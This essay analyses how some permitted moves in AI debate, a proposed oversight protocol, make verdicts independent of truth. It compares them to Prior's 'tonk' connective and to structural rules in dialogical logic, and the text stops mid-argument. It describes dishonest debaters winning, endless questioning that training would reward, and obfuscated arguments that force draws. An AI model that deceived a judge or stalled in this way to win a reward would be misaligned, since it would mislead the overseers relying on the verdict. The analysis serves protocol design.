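# Degenerate moves in AI debate: how a permitted kind of move can make every claim win, and the rules meant to stop it

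## How a debate game works and how one kind of move can ruin it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge weaker than either, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honest debaters would tend to win, so AI systems would learn to give true answers to questions no human judge could settle alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol for scalable oversight, the problem of how humans can reliably supervise systems more capable than themselves.

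A debate protocol is the set of rules for who may say what and when, when the debate ends, and how the judge decides. Some protocols permit a kind of move that lets a debater win, or avoid losing, whether or not their claim is true. Under such a protocol, the verdict is not evidence for or against the claim. Such moves occur in logic games as well as in AI debate, and the rules proposed to stop them often hinder honest debaters too.

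### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version, two agents debate one question. Each agent states an answer, which may be the same as the other's, and then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins by following a plain-language instruction, such as to favour the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other mislead the judge.

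Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper for general readers, *AI safety via debate*, describes this process as narrowing the dispute to simpler and simpler facts, until it reaches one the judge can check directly.

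Suppose Alice had said "Wait, no, Hawaii!" instead of raising the passport. Irving and colleagues hold that she should then lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If players could change their answers like this, they could escape every refutation, even though the same change of mind would be sensible between two people planning a holiday.

"AI safety via debate" reports one machine-learning experiment, which gives an idea of how much it can matter whether a liar must commit to a specific claim. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the six-pixel games. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won on any wrong guess by the judge, that fell to 74.4%. With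 four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%. Even the lower figures beat the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels (59.4% with six, 48.2% with four), so the game still helped the judge under the looser rule, though by less.

### Game trees and winning strategies

The game tree is a diagram of every debate the rules allow. Its root is the opening position, and each branch is a permitted move that leads to a new position. A single debate follows one path from the root to a win for one side.

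A strategy is a plan that gives a player a move for every position in which that player might have to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* calls a strategy winning if the player who follows it wins whatever the other side does. Two opponents can't both have a winning strategy, since playing the two against each other would produce two winners. In a game of finite length with no draws and nothing hidden from the players, one player always has a winning strategy, as the mathematician Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913. You can find out which player by working backwards from the ends of the game tree, checking at each position whether the player to move has a branch that leads to a forced win. "Best play" means play in which neither side gives up a winning position.

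In a debate with a turn limit and a predictable judge, either the defender or the attacker of each claim can force a win. The protocol works if the defender can do so exactly when the claim is true. Logicians have long had games with this property. In one by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, two players break down a sentence of formal logic piece by piece. The defender picks which half to continue with at every "or", the attacker picks at every "and", and the defender can force a win exactly when the sentence is true.

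Debate theorists split the requirement into completeness and soundness, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines as follows. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, its defender can win by arguing honestly, no matter what the opponent does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, an honest opponent can defeat it with overwhelming probability, no matter what the defender does. Soundness is probabilistic because the paper's protocol involves random choices.

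A judge who reads one path can settle a question whose full answer is the entire tree. Irving and colleagues explain why with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one agent, Alice, can give H a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H accepts", the class NP. If an opponent, Bob, can answer with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Alice then wins if some x survives every possible y. H reads only one y, which is enough because Bob has every reason to pick the most damaging one. Each further exchange adds another pair of quantifiers. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's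 length, optimal debate can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob points to a false one. They repeat this with that half, and after about n rounds the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

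The theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side may need an exponential number of computing steps, and offers protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Debaters with limited computing power also face obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws that neither side can feasibly find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that under classic rules these arguments let a dishonest debater force a draw. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) adds that a winning strategy may exist that no training process can find. These problems come from the players' limits, but a bad enough move in the rules spoils a debate even between perfect players before a perfect judge,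 as a very small game shows.

### A toy debate

Eight jars of coins stand in a row. Somebody has written down a claim about the total, which Alice defends and Bob attacks. The judge can add, but has time to open only one jar. Three kinds of move are available:

- **Assert.** Alice, who goes first, splits the jars into two halves and states a count for each. The two counts must add up to the number she is defending.
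- **Challenge.** Bob picks one of the two counts. Alice must then split that group of jars in the same way. Once Bob challenges the count for a single jar, the judge opens it, and Alice wins if her count is right and loses if it is wrong.
- **Concede.** Either player may give up, and the other wins.

Say the jars hold 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, 5, 2 and 8 coins, 40 in all. If the claim is "40", Alice states the true count every time. Whichever counts Bob picks, the jar the judge finally opens holds the number of coins Alice said it did.

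If the claim is 41, Alice needs two counts that add up to 41, so at least one is wrong. She might say 20 and 21. Bob challenges the 21, which covers the last four jars. She says 10 and 11, and he challenges the 11. She says 2 and 9, he challenges the 9, and the judge opens the last jar and finds 8 coins. Alice could have added the extra coin to a different jar's count, but she had to add it somewhere. Bob needs to find only one wrong count, however many of the others are right. Irving and colleagues want the same rule for AI debate, and contrast it with competitive human debating, where speakers are penalized for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

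So the toy game is complete and sound. It also scales well, because with 1,048,576 jars the debate takes twenty rounds and the judge still opens only one jar.

A fourth kind of move would let either player, on their turn, **declare the matter settled**, and whoever did so first would win. Alice has the first turn, so she could win this way whether her claim was "40", "41" or "four million". The game would still be complete, because an honest defender of a true claim could still win, but it would no longer be sound, because Alice could win with a false claim before Bob got to speak. If Bob had the first turn instead, every claim would lose, so the result would depend on who went first and not on the jars.

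We can replace that move with one that lets Bob ask **"why?"** about anything Alice has said, as often as he likes. Alice must always answer, and she wins only once no question is outstanding. If Bob asks why there are 8 coins in the last jar, Alice might answer that she counted them. He can then ask why her counting shows that, and when she says she counts carefully, he can ask why he should believe it. Bob can do this without knowing anything about the jars, and since he never has to stop, Alice never wins. A time limit doesn't help her if Bob has the last turn. With a limit of a hundred turns, he can use the hundredth to ask "why?" again, leaving a question unanswered. Every claim now loses, including "40", so this version is sound (no false claim gets through) but not complete.

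The "settled" move is an exaggerated example, but the unlimited "why?" is a familiar problem. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, a review of rule systems for arguments between people or programs, Prakken (2006) lists claiming, asking why and conceding among the most common moves. He also notes that in many such systems the parties can go on forever. One claims p, the other asks why p, the first offers q as a reason, and the other asks why q. He says that, in general, one can prove that such dialogues end only if the reasons must come from an agreed body of knowledge or from the speakers' stock of beliefs.

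Philosophers have argued over whether endless questioning is a problem. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, compares two rules. Under "dialogical egalitarianism", a speaker must support or withdraw any assertion that someone questions, so a sufficiently stubborn questioner can stop a speaker from establishing anything. Under "dialogical foundationalism", a speaker need not defend some claims until the questioner gives a reason to think them false, and just asking "why?" is not enough. Rhode prefers the egalitarian rule for analytic philosophy. Rescorla, in *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009), likewise argues that the endless chain of reasons is nothing to worry about, partly because few people keep asking, and a speaker who fails to convince one of them may go on believing the claim.

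Neither consolation helps much in AI debate. Training rewards Bob for winning, so if endless questioning wins, we should expect training to produce an endless questioner. Endless questioning is also much easier to learn than finding the bad jar. Alice may still privately believe the claim, but that doesn't help, because the debate's only purpose was to get the judge's verdict.

### Degenerate move types

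Both additions do the same kind of harm. Suppose a protocol gives a claim's defender a winning strategy exactly when the claim is true. A move type is *degenerate* for that protocol if allowing it makes the outcome under best play independent of whether the claim is true. "Degenerate move type" is a working label coined here; the literature on AI debate has no settled term for the idea.

The condition that the protocol works without the move excludes failures that the move doesn't cause. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, truth makes no difference to the outcome, whatever moves are allowed. The same is true if the judge simply sides with the smoother talker. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* raises that worry about debate in general, that a liar can win by being more convincing than the truth-teller. In the toy game the judge never misjudges a jar, so any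 failure comes from the rules.

Whether a move is degenerate also depends on the other rules. If the game keeps the unlimited "why?" and the hundred-turn limit, but gives Alice the last turn and counts any reply as an answer, the move becomes harmless because Bob gains nothing by asking. He can still defeat a false claim by challenging counts until the judge opens a jar. The "settled" move is also harmless if players may use it only after an opened jar has proved them right. A designer who finds a degenerate move therefore has options besides banning it. The bluntest is to make anyone who uses the move lose immediately. This leaves the same winning strategies as a ban would, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about rule-breaking in logic games generally.

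Irving and colleagues identified pleading ignorance as one such move in 2018. They wanted debaters to be able to admit ignorance, because some questions are too hard and an honest "nobody can tell" is better than a confident error. But debate would be useless if an agent could get away with pleading ignorance on any question, so they require the agent to argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. If Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, Bob may try to show an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If she says that a board game will run too long for a hundred-move debate to settle, they play it out, and Bob refutes her if he wins within a hundred moves. Irving and colleagues admit that people can only partly check whether this rule works. People can notice when debaters plead ignorance so often that debate becomes useless, but they may miss cases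 where Alice should have pleaded ignorance and Bob had no way to win by pointing that out.

Pleading ignorance and asking "why?" are sometimes the right moves, so a designer has to check two things about any move. A move is logically admissible if its conclusion follows from what it relies on. It is procedurally admissible if the rules let this debater make it at this point, in this form and at this length. Bob's hundredth "why?" makes no inference, so its logic can't be faulted, but a protocol that permits it still can't determine whether there are 40 coins or 41.

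## Tonk: a logical rule that lets every claim be proved

Logicians have known since 1960 that two harmless-looking rules can make every claim provable. In that year the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, a word that joins two sentences into one as "and" and "or" do, and called it "tonk". It has two rules:

- **Introduction.** From A, infer "A tonk B".
- **Elimination.** From "A tonk B", infer B.

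Each rule resembles one that everybody accepts. As Rahman and Redmond (2016), in *Armonía Dialógica*, point out, Prior took half of the introduction rules for "or" and half of the elimination rules for "and". From "it is raining" you may infer "it is raining or it is snowing", and from "it is raining and it is snowing" you may infer "it is snowing". With both rules attached to one word, two steps lead from the last of the eight jars to any total you like:

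1. The last jar holds 8 coins. (Given.)
2. The last jar holds 8 coins tonk the jars hold four million coins in all. (From 1, by introduction.)
3. The jars hold four million coins in all. (From 2, by elimination.)

These steps work for any A and B, so every claim follows from every other, including its own negation. Ordinary logic also lets us prove some sentences, such as "if A then A", from no premises. With tonk, we can start from one of those and prove any sentence without premises.

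Prior was arguing against inferentialism, the view that a logical word gets its meaning from the rules for using it in inferences. On that view, his two rules would give tonk a meaning, and he thought the result absurd. He concluded that we must know what a connective means before we can judge whether the rules for it are valid. Inferentialists replied by looking for a condition that the rules for "and" meet but the rules for tonk don't.

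### Belnap's test

In 1962, Nuel Belnap proposed a test for rules that add a new connective to a system of logic. The rules fail if the enlarged system can derive a sentence in the old vocabulary, which lacks the new connective, from other sentences in that vocabulary when the old system couldn't. Logicians call an enlarged system that passes this test a conservative extension of the old one. In symbols, where Γ ⊢ C means that C can be derived from the premises Γ, the extension is conservative if, for all Γ and C in the old vocabulary, Γ ⊢ C holds in the new system only when it already held in the old one.

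Tonk fails this test because it allows a new derivation between sentences that don't contain it. Let p and q be two unrelated basic sentences. The old system can't derive q from p, but adding tonk lets us derive "p tonk q" from p, and then q from "p tonk q".

The rules for "and" pass this test. If someone has derived both A and B, joins them into "A and B", and then infers A, they can delete those last two steps because they already had A. The logician Gerhard Gentzen noticed in 1932 that such detours are removable. The tonk proof makes a detour from A to "A tonk B" and then to B, but B appeared nowhere earlier, so nobody can delete the detour and keep the conclusion.

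Whether tonk fails Belnap's test depends on the system you start with. If that system already derived everything from everything, tonk would pass, because it would add no new derivations among the old statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* also notes problems with treating conservative extension as enough to show that a connective exists. And the test looks at what the whole system proves after the addition, so it can reject tonk without showing which feature of the two rules causes the problem.

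The philosopher Michael Dummett's idea of harmony concerns the rules themselves. An elimination rule should let us infer from a sentence exactly what its introduction rule required. Tonk violates this because its introduction rule requires only A, while its elimination rule gives B. The constructive type theory of Per Martin-Löf, in which proofs are objects that one can compute with, expresses harmony as an equation. A proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. Eliminating "and" on the left applies a function p that picks out the first member, so p((a, b)) = a. A proof of "A tonk B" contains only a, yet elimination has to return a proof of B. Rahman and Redmond conclude that no sensible equation could specify what elimination returns.

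### Logic as a debate

Dialogical logic, which Paul Lorenzen began in the late 1950s and Kuno Lorenz developed, offers a different way to find the fault. It explains a logical word by the way people attack and defend sentences that contain it. One player, the Proponent, states a thesis, and the other, the Opponent, challenges it. The particle rules give the permitted challenge and defence for each connective:

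| The speaker states | The other player challenges by | The speaker defends by |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | choosing one half and asking for it | stating that half |
| A or B | asking for a half | choosing a half and stating it |
| if A then B | stating A | stating B |
| not A | stating A | (no defence) |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* relates these rules to everyday argument. Someone who claims "A and B" has to be able to argue for both, so an opponent can choose which one to ask for. Someone who claims "A or B" has to argue for only one, and can choose the easier.

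Structural rules govern the course of play. Under one, the Proponent may state a basic sentence (one with no logical words) only after the Opponent has stated it. Under another, a player with no move left loses.

Alice is again the Proponent and Bob the Opponent. Her thesis is "if (p and q) then p", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022). Bob challenges it by stating "p and q". Alice must answer with p, but she may not state it until Bob has, so she challenges his sentence and asks for its left half. Bob has to state p. Alice can then state it too, and Bob has no move left.

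Alice can also win because Bob played badly. If her thesis is "p and (if p then p)" and Bob asks for the right half, she wins easily. If he asks for the left half, she needs p, which he hasn't said, and she loses. A thesis therefore counts as valid in this game, meaning true whatever the facts are, only if Alice, the Proponent, has a winning strategy for it. Soundness and completeness carry over to this game with "valid" in place of "true".

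### Tonk as a move in the game

Rahman and Redmond explain that how a rule of proof carries over into the game depends on who is speaking. An introduction rule describes what the Proponent needs to win with a sentence she has stated. An elimination rule describes what she can get from a sentence the Opponent has stated. For "and", the single line in the table gives both rules. If Alice says "A and B", Bob chooses which half she must defend, so she must be ready to defend either. If Bob says it, Alice chooses, so she can get whichever half she wants.

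Tonk's introduction rule derives "A tonk B" from A alone, so when Alice says "A tonk B" and Bob challenges her, she answers with A. The elimination rule derives B from "A tonk B", so when Bob says "A tonk B" and Alice challenges him, he has to answer with B. No single line in the table can produce both answers. Rahman writes in the lecture slides *Remarks on Dialogical Meaning* that, when defending the sentence, the Opponent must state its tail (B) and the Proponent its head (A).

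Rahman also describes a related connective called "tunk", in which the bias toward the Proponent, here Alice, is easier to see. If Alice says "A tunk B", she may defend either half, as if it were "or", but if Bob says it, she may demand both halves, as if it were "and".

Adding tonk to the game this way still doesn't let Alice win everything. Suppose her thesis is "if p then q". Bob challenges it by stating p, and Alice needs q but can't get it. Tonk can't help her because each move only takes apart a sentence that somebody has already stated, and nobody has stated one containing tonk.

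She also needs permission to propose a lemma, an intermediate claim on the way to her thesis. Bob can either accept the lemma, which counts as stating it himself, or refuse it, in which case she has to defend it. Mathematicians use lemmas constantly, and logicians call the matching rule of proof "cut". Rahman (2012), in *Negation in the Logic of First Degree Entailment and Tonk*, notes that once we allow cut, we can get from any sentence to any other.

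Suppose that in the game Bob has stated p and Alice proposes the lemma "p tonk q". If he refuses it and challenges her, she answers with p, which he has already stated, and he has no moves left. If he accepts it, she challenges him, and he has to answer with q. She then states q and wins. If Bob's challenge gives her no p to use, she can propose "(if r then r) tonk q", whose first half she can always defend. The Proponent can therefore force a win with any thesis, valid or invalid, which makes tonk a degenerate move type in this game.

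Lemmas don't cause this problem with the four ordinary connectives. If Alice proposes "p and q" instead, Bob refuses it and asks for q, and she is no better off than before. Gentzen proved the corresponding fact about proofs in 1935, showing that you can prove anything without cut that you can prove with it.

### The same rule for both players

Rahman and Redmond argue that particle rules have to be the same whoever is speaking. They call these "rules for anonymous players", and other writers call the property player independence. Their reason is that if "and" committed Alice to one thing and Bob to another, the two wouldn't be disagreeing about the same sentence, and the exchange would make no sense.

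A version of tonk that obeys this requirement must have a single rule, and there are only a few to choose from. None leaves Alice with her trick:

| Rule for "A tonk B", whoever says it | What it then amounts to | How Bob answers the lemma "p tonk q" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker answers with B | B | He refuses it, and Alice can't state q |
| The speaker answers with A | A | He accepts it, and owes her only p |
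| The speaker chooses a half | A or B | He accepts it, and chooses p |
| The challenger chooses a half | A and B | He refuses it, and asks for q |

The first rule clashes with Prior's introduction rule and the second with his elimination rule. Rahman and Redmond print these two clashes the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the argument. They observe that if the third rule really gives the speaker a choice, nothing explains why the Proponent should always answer with A and the Opponent always with B. A winning strategy would have to cover the case where Bob says A.

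So when tonk gets one rule for everyone, it becomes either a word we already had or a roundabout way of stating one of its halves. Rahman and Redmond take this to show that harmony needs no separate condition. Under a shared particle rule, Alice has the same choices when attacking Bob's sentence as Bob has when attacking hers, so what the Proponent can extract from a sentence always matches what she would have to provide for it.

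Rahman and Redmond support this with a result about type theory, which they work out for "and". Type theory has one equality for taking apart a pair you have just put together, and another for putting back together a pair you have taken apart. They derive both from a single rule of the game, which lets either player ask the other to confirm that the object they gave is the component they were required to give. The rule gives the first equality when applied to the Opponent's sentences and the second when applied to the Proponent's.

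### Does player independence explain the fault?

Player independence may forbid tonk without explaining what is wrong with it. The game already has a rule that binds only the Proponent, who can't state a basic sentence until the other player has stated it. Rahman and Redmond defend this exception by arguing that if both players had to wait, neither could ever state a basic sentence. They also class it as a structural rule, and structural rules don't give connectives their meaning. Their defense is reasonable, but it doesn't yet show that a particle rule does harm when it treats the players differently.

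The lemma move shows the problem with tonk. A lemma is a sentence that either player may end up stating. If Bob refuses it, Alice has to defend it, and if he accepts it, she can draw conclusions from it. Under a shared rule, she can conclude only what she would have been able to defend. When the lemma is "p tonk q", she has to defend p but can conclude q.

The opposite rule, "reverse tonk", gives every choice to the Opponent. When Alice states "p reverse-tonk q", she must defend whichever half Bob asks for. When Bob states it, he may answer with whichever half he likes. Alice cannot win with an invalid thesis, since we could read the word as "and" throughout, with Bob conceding less than "and" requires. But she now loses debates she should win. Let S be "p reverse-tonk q", and let her thesis be "if S then S". Bob states S, and whenever she challenges it he answers with q. When she states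 S in her turn, he asks for p, which she may not say, so she loses even though her thesis is only that a sentence implies itself.

A connective that favours the Proponent therefore makes the game unsound, and one that favours the Opponent makes it incomplete. Player independence prevents both errors, and it explains what is wrong with tonk more fully than Belnap's test, which reverse tonk would pass.

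Maruyama (2016), in *Prior's tonk, notions of logic, and levels of inconsistency*, reaches a compatible diagnosis by a different argument, blaming the inconsistency on equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. Maruyama adds that nothing is wrong with tonk if we treat logic as a theory of proofs rather than propositions, so whether tonk is faulty depends partly on what we want logic to describe.

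Player independence doesn't exclude every bad connective. Stephen Read devised a one-word sentence, written •, that means "this sentence is false". Its particle rule can be the same for both players, with either one answering a challenge to • by stating "not •". But a player attacks "not •" by stating •, which the other player can then challenge, so the debate never ends. Rahman therefore adds a second condition, the sub-formula property, which requires the statements used to attack or defend a sentence to be parts of that sentence. "Not •" isn't a part of •, so this condition excludes •.

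Rahman would like to prove in general that a connective makes everything provable exactly when it has no player-independent rule with the sub-formula property. He proves only that connectives whose rules have the shape of tonk's or tunk's can't have such a rule. The full equivalence can't be right as he states it, because reverse tonk has no such rule but doesn't make everything provable.

Rahman and Redmond's test has a bigger gap for anyone designing debates, because it applies to rules that give words their meaning, and most moves in an AI debate aren't of that kind. Giving both players the same rules didn't protect the jar game from the "settled" move, which either player could use. Unequal rules aren't always a mistake either, since some AI debate protocols deliberately give their two debaters different roles.

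### Logics in which proofs do not chain

A different response keeps tonk's lopsided rules and gives up cut, or transitivity, the principle that if B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Belnap observed that the two rules yield "B follows from A" only if transitivity is assumed. According to *The Meaning of Tonk*, logicians long treated this principle as too central to dispute, along with the principle of identity, that every sentence follows from itself. Recent work on paradoxes has explored logics in which one or the other can fail.

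In a logic without transitivity (chaining), "p tonk q" can follow from p, and q can follow from "p tonk q", while q doesn't follow from p. This happens in the game without lemmas, where Alice can win "if p then (p tonk q)" and "if (p tonk q) then q", but not "if p then q". Tonk passes Belnap's test in that game, because it never comes up in a debate over a thesis that doesn't contain it. Tonk therefore proves everything only when combined with chaining, so someone who has other reasons to doubt chaining doesn't have to conclude that tonk is at fault.

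*Talking with Tonkers* goes further in tonk's defence. It argues that tonk didn't refute unrestricted inferentialism, although nearly everyone thinks it did. Unrestricted inferentialism is the position that any collection of inference rules can give an expression a meaning, and that the rules which do so are automatically valid.

Even if tonk has a meaning, a judge who wants to learn about p and q has to be careful with it. Suppose Alice wins one debate on "if p then (p tonk q)" and a separate debate on "if (p tonk q) then q". Both verdicts are correct by the rules of the game. If the judge then combines them, as people normally do with claims they believe they have established, the judge will infer q from p. Combining the verdicts this way makes the lemma move for Alice, even though the rules don't include that move.

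A ban on combining any verdicts would prevent this, but it would be absurdly restrictive. You could establish that a bridge meets the building code, and that every bridge which meets the code will carry a bus, and still not be allowed to conclude that this bridge will carry a bus. A narrower ban would cover only lemmas that contain tonk, since lemmas built from the ordinary connectives are safe. That works in a formal language, where the designer has the full list of connectives and can check the rule for each. In a debate in English, the judge would first have to notice that defending a claim containing a certain word commits one debater to less than accepting it commits the other.

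## Rules on copying, repetition and order in argument games

The particle rules for "and", "or", "if" and "not" treat both players alike, but they don't make a useful game on their own. The game also needs structural rules for who may state a basic sentence, how often a player may repeat a move, and which challenge a player must answer first. Dropping one of these rules lets Alice win any basic claim, while dropping another prevents her from winning anything.

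### The copying rule

Players attack a sentence through its main connective. A basic sentence has no connective, so nobody can attack it, and a player who may state basic sentences at will has a large advantage.

Suppose Alice may state a basic sentence p as her thesis, even though Bob hasn't stated it first. Bob can't attack p and has no other move, so he loses. Alice can win "the jars hold 40 coins" this way, and then win "the jars hold 41 coins" in a second debate. She can't win every thesis, because if hers is "not p", Bob states p and she has no move left. In effect, every basic sentence counts as true in this game, however many coins the jars hold.

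The copying rule from the tonk game prevents this by letting Alice state a basic sentence only after Bob has stated it.

| Thesis | Without the copying rule | With the copying rule |
|---|---|---|
| p | Alice states p, Bob has no move, and she wins | Alice may not state p, so she can't even open the debate |
| if p then p | Bob states p, Alice states p, and she wins | Bob states p, Alice copies it, and she wins |
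| if p then q | Bob states p, Alice states q, and she wins | Bob states p, Alice may not state q, and she loses |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the rule with the idea in Plato's *Gorgias* that the best ground for a statement is that the opponent has already conceded it. Everything Bob says comes from taking Alice's thesis apart, so whatever she copies from him was already in the thesis. If she wins, it is because of the thesis's logical form, not a fact she brought in.

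Letting Alice state a basic sentence only after Bob has stated it suits a test of logical validity, but it would severely hamper a debate about facts. Even if the last jar holds 8 coins, Alice can't say so until Bob does, and Bob has no reason to. Bob could instead grant some basic sentences before the debate starts, which Alice may then use. Or the rules could let players ask for the reason behind a basic sentence, as Rahman and others do in a framework called Immanent Reasoning. In the encyclopedia's example, a speaker who says that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal might offer a passport as the reason. In the jar game, the judge could open a jar.

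Loosening the copying rule slightly can do almost as much damage as dropping it. In *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, Alama (2013) wanted a game to match a logic that accepts "not p or not not p" but not "p or not p". One natural-looking change was to let Alice state p once Bob had stated either p or "not p". She could then win "not p or not not p", but she could also win "if not p then p". Bob challenges by stating "not p", Alice states p, and he has no move. She can also win "not not p" for any basic p. Bob has to challenge it by stating "not p", she attacks that with p, and nobody can attack p. She still can't win "the jars hold 41 coins", but she can win "it is not the case that the jars don't hold 41 coins".

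A very similar change, which lets Alice state p once Bob has stated p or "not not p", seems harmless. Alama proved that everything Alice can win with it belongs to the intended logic, which is weaker than classical logic. Alama had good reasons for both changes, and only playing the games out showed which one was safe. The difference is easy to see in hindsight, since Bob concedes something close to p when he states "not not p" but the opposite when he states "not p".

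### Repetition and delay

In 1985 Walter Felscher published the first complete proof that a game of this kind matches intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement means claiming to have a proof of it. In his version a debate may go on forever, and Alice wins only when Bob has no move left, so Bob can prevent her from winning by keeping the debate going.

Alice should be able to defend "if p then p". Bob challenges it by stating p, and she answers with p. But if Bob may challenge the same sentence as many times as he likes, he can state p again, and she has to answer again. He can keep challenging any thesis this way, so she never wins. Unlimited repetition of challenges is therefore a degenerate move type in this game, and it does the same harm as the unlimited "why?" in the jar game. Felscher's rules let Bob challenge each of Alice's statements only once.

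The same limit on Alice would be a mistake. Let her thesis be "not (p and not p)", the principle that a statement and its negation aren't both true. Bob challenges it by stating "p and not p". Alice asks for the left half, and he states p. She challenges the same sentence again by asking for the right half, and he states "not p". She attacks this with p, which she may now copy, and he has no move. If she could ask only once, she would get either p, which she can't attack, or "not p", which she can attack only with a p that Bob hasn't stated. She would lose the game either way, even though her thesis is one of the most basic principles of logic.

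Felscher can safely let Alice repeat her challenges, because an endless debate doesn't count as a win for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "if not everything lacks a certain property, then something has it", which isn't a theorem of intuitionistic logic. Alice can keep attacking the same statement of Bob's, starting the same four-move exchange each time, without ever running out of moves or winning.

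Other versions of the game make every debate finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents one in which Bob chooses a number after hearing the thesis, and then Alice chooses hers. Neither may challenge the same statement more times than their own number. A large number rarely helps, because a player who can answer a challenge once can usually answer it again. Alice only needs to choose 2 when the thesis is "not (p and not p)".

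### Which challenge to answer first

Felscher's rules also restrict answers. A player with several unanswered challenges may answer only the latest, and may answer each challenge only once.

Suppose Alice's thesis is "p or not p". Bob asks her to state one half. She may not state p, because Bob hasn't stated it, so she states "not p". Bob challenges that by stating p. Alice may now state p too, but she has no move that would let her use it. A "not" sentence has no defence, she has already answered Bob's request for a half and can't answer it again, and she can't attack p, so she loses.

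If Alice may return to earlier challenges and answer them again, she goes back to Bob's request and this time states p. Bob has no move left, so she wins. With this change, and a limit on Bob's replies discussed below, the game matches classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Alice can win more claims than before, but she can still win neither p nor "if p then q", so the change doesn't make every claim win.

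Classical logic requires lifting both restrictions on Alice's answers. The one-answer rule stops her from winning "p or not p", and the rule that the latest challenge comes first stops her from winning "if not not p then p". In the second case, Bob challenges by stating "not not p", Alice attacks this with "not p", and Bob attacks that with p. She could now win by answering his first challenge with p, but she must answer his second challenge first, and it has no answer.

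Alice's change of answer in the classical game resembles the "Wait, no, Hawaii!" that Irving and colleagues want a judge to punish. It does no harm here, because she claimed only that one half or the other is true, and her second answer repeats something Bob has said. But a judge can't learn from her win which half is true. The intuitionistic rule is better for that purpose, because it makes Alice choose a half and keep that choice.

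### Altering Felscher's rules

Uckelman, Alama and Knoks (2014), in *A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem*, propose a test for the game that results from adding or removing any of these rules. Whenever Alice has a winning strategy for A and another for "if A then B", she must also have one for B. Otherwise, they don't count the sentences she can win as a logic.

Felscher's set consists of the copying rule, the one-challenge limit on Bob, and the two restrictions on answers. He also considered a fifth rule, under which Bob may react only to Alice's most recent move. Adding it to the full set makes no difference to what Alice can win. Once the restrictions on answers are gone, it makes a great deal of difference:

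| Rules in force besides copying and one challenge per statement | What Alice can win | Do wins for A and "if A then B" guarantee B? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest challenge first, and one answer per challenge | Intuitionistic logic | Yes |
| Bob reacts only to the latest move | Classical logic | Yes |
| None | "N", a part of classical logic | Yes |
| One answer per challenge | A collection too irregular to count as a logic | No |

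Uckelman and colleagues obtained N by removing the fifth rule from the classical set. In N, Bob can stall by repeating his answers. Alice won the earlier debate over "if (p and q) then p" by asking Bob for p and copying it. In N, after she copies p, Bob may answer the same request again by restating p. She then has to move, he answers a third time, and the debate never ends.

Bob can do this whenever Alice asks him something he can answer. To win in N, she can therefore attack only his "not" sentences, which have no answer. She can win only theorems of classical logic, so no invalid claim wins. But she loses many claims she should win, and the result can depend on how a claim is worded. For example, she can win "p or not p" but not "(p and p) or not (p and p)", although "p and p" is equivalent to p.

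In N, if Alice has winning strategies for A and for "if A then B", she still has one for B, though partly because she can do so little with an "if". If A is built with "and", "or" or "if", she can't attack it without giving Bob a chance to stall, so her winning strategy for "if A then B" has to win B without any help from A. If A is a basic sentence, she can't have a winning strategy for A in the first place. Uckelman and colleagues show that if A is a "not" sentence, she can remove her attacks on A from the strategy and still win B.

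Other familiar patterns fail. Normally, if B follows from A, then anything that leads to A also leads to B, but Alama and Uckelman give a counterexample in *Proof rules for the dialogical logic N*. Alice can win "if not not p then p", but she can't win "if (if q then not not p) then (if q then p)".

Restoring the fifth rule stops the stalling, but it also prevents Bob from returning to an earlier point, which people often do in real arguments. Alama remarks that the rule has no obvious counterpart in everyday dialogue. Uckelman found that a milder remedy, limiting how many times Bob may repeat himself, is enough to recover classical logic.

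The last row of the table is worse than N. Under its rules, Alice may answer challenges in any order, but each only once. Let A be "if not not p then p" and B be "p or not p".

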